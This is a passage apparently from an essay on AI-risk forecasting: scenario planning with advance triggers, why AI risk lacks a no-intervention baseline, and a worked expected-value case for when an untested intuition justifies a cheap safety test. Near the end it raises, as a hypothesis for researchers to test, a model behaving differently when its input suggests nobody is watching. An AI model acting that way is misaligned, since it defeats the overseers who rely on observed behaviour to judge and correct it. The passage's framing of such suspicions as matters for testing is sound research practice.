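Governments can put off part of that choice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends preparing for several futures and deciding in advance what would prompt a change of plan, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks. It notes that defense planners prepare for serious attacks without first agreeing on how likely they are. With this approach, a wrong forecast does less harm if the signs appear early enough and the government can act on them in time.

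Planners also need to know how their actions would change the risk. One commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasts AI with asteroids, whose danger scientists can estimate by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on controlling their systems as a normal part of making a useful product. Two people can therefore give the same probability of catastrophe but disagree about what would reduce it.

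### Intuition as a warning

An untested intuition can still justify a cheap check. Suppose a safety test costs $10,000 and would prevent $80,000 of damage if the system is dangerous. The test is worth running if the chance of danger is above 12.5 percent. If that chance starts at 10 percent and a warning from an untested judge raises it to 13 percent, the warning justifies the test. It would not justify a decision that makes sense only above 50 percent, such as abandoning an expensive project.

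False alarms limit how much weight the intuition deserves. If 100 of 1,000 cases were dangerous, the judge would give 58 correct warnings and 378 false ones. People could start to ignore the warnings, or spend so much time on them that they neglect better-supported concerns.

An engineer who has watched hundreds of training runs and feels that something is off about the latest one may have detected a real anomaly, much as a physician may notice that a case fits no familiar pattern. That feeling deserves more attention than the same engineer's feeling that AI will end badly, or well, which has no comparable experience behind it.

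Intuition can also suggest hypotheses, and a good hypothesis can come from someone with a poor forecasting record. If a researcher suspects that a model behaves differently when its input suggests that nobody is watching, others can test this without first deciding whether to trust the researcher. Laboratories could record such suspicions before testing them, and keep the wrong ones on record. After a few hundred cases, they could replace a guess about a researcher's skill, like the 20 percent in the example, with an estimate based on results.
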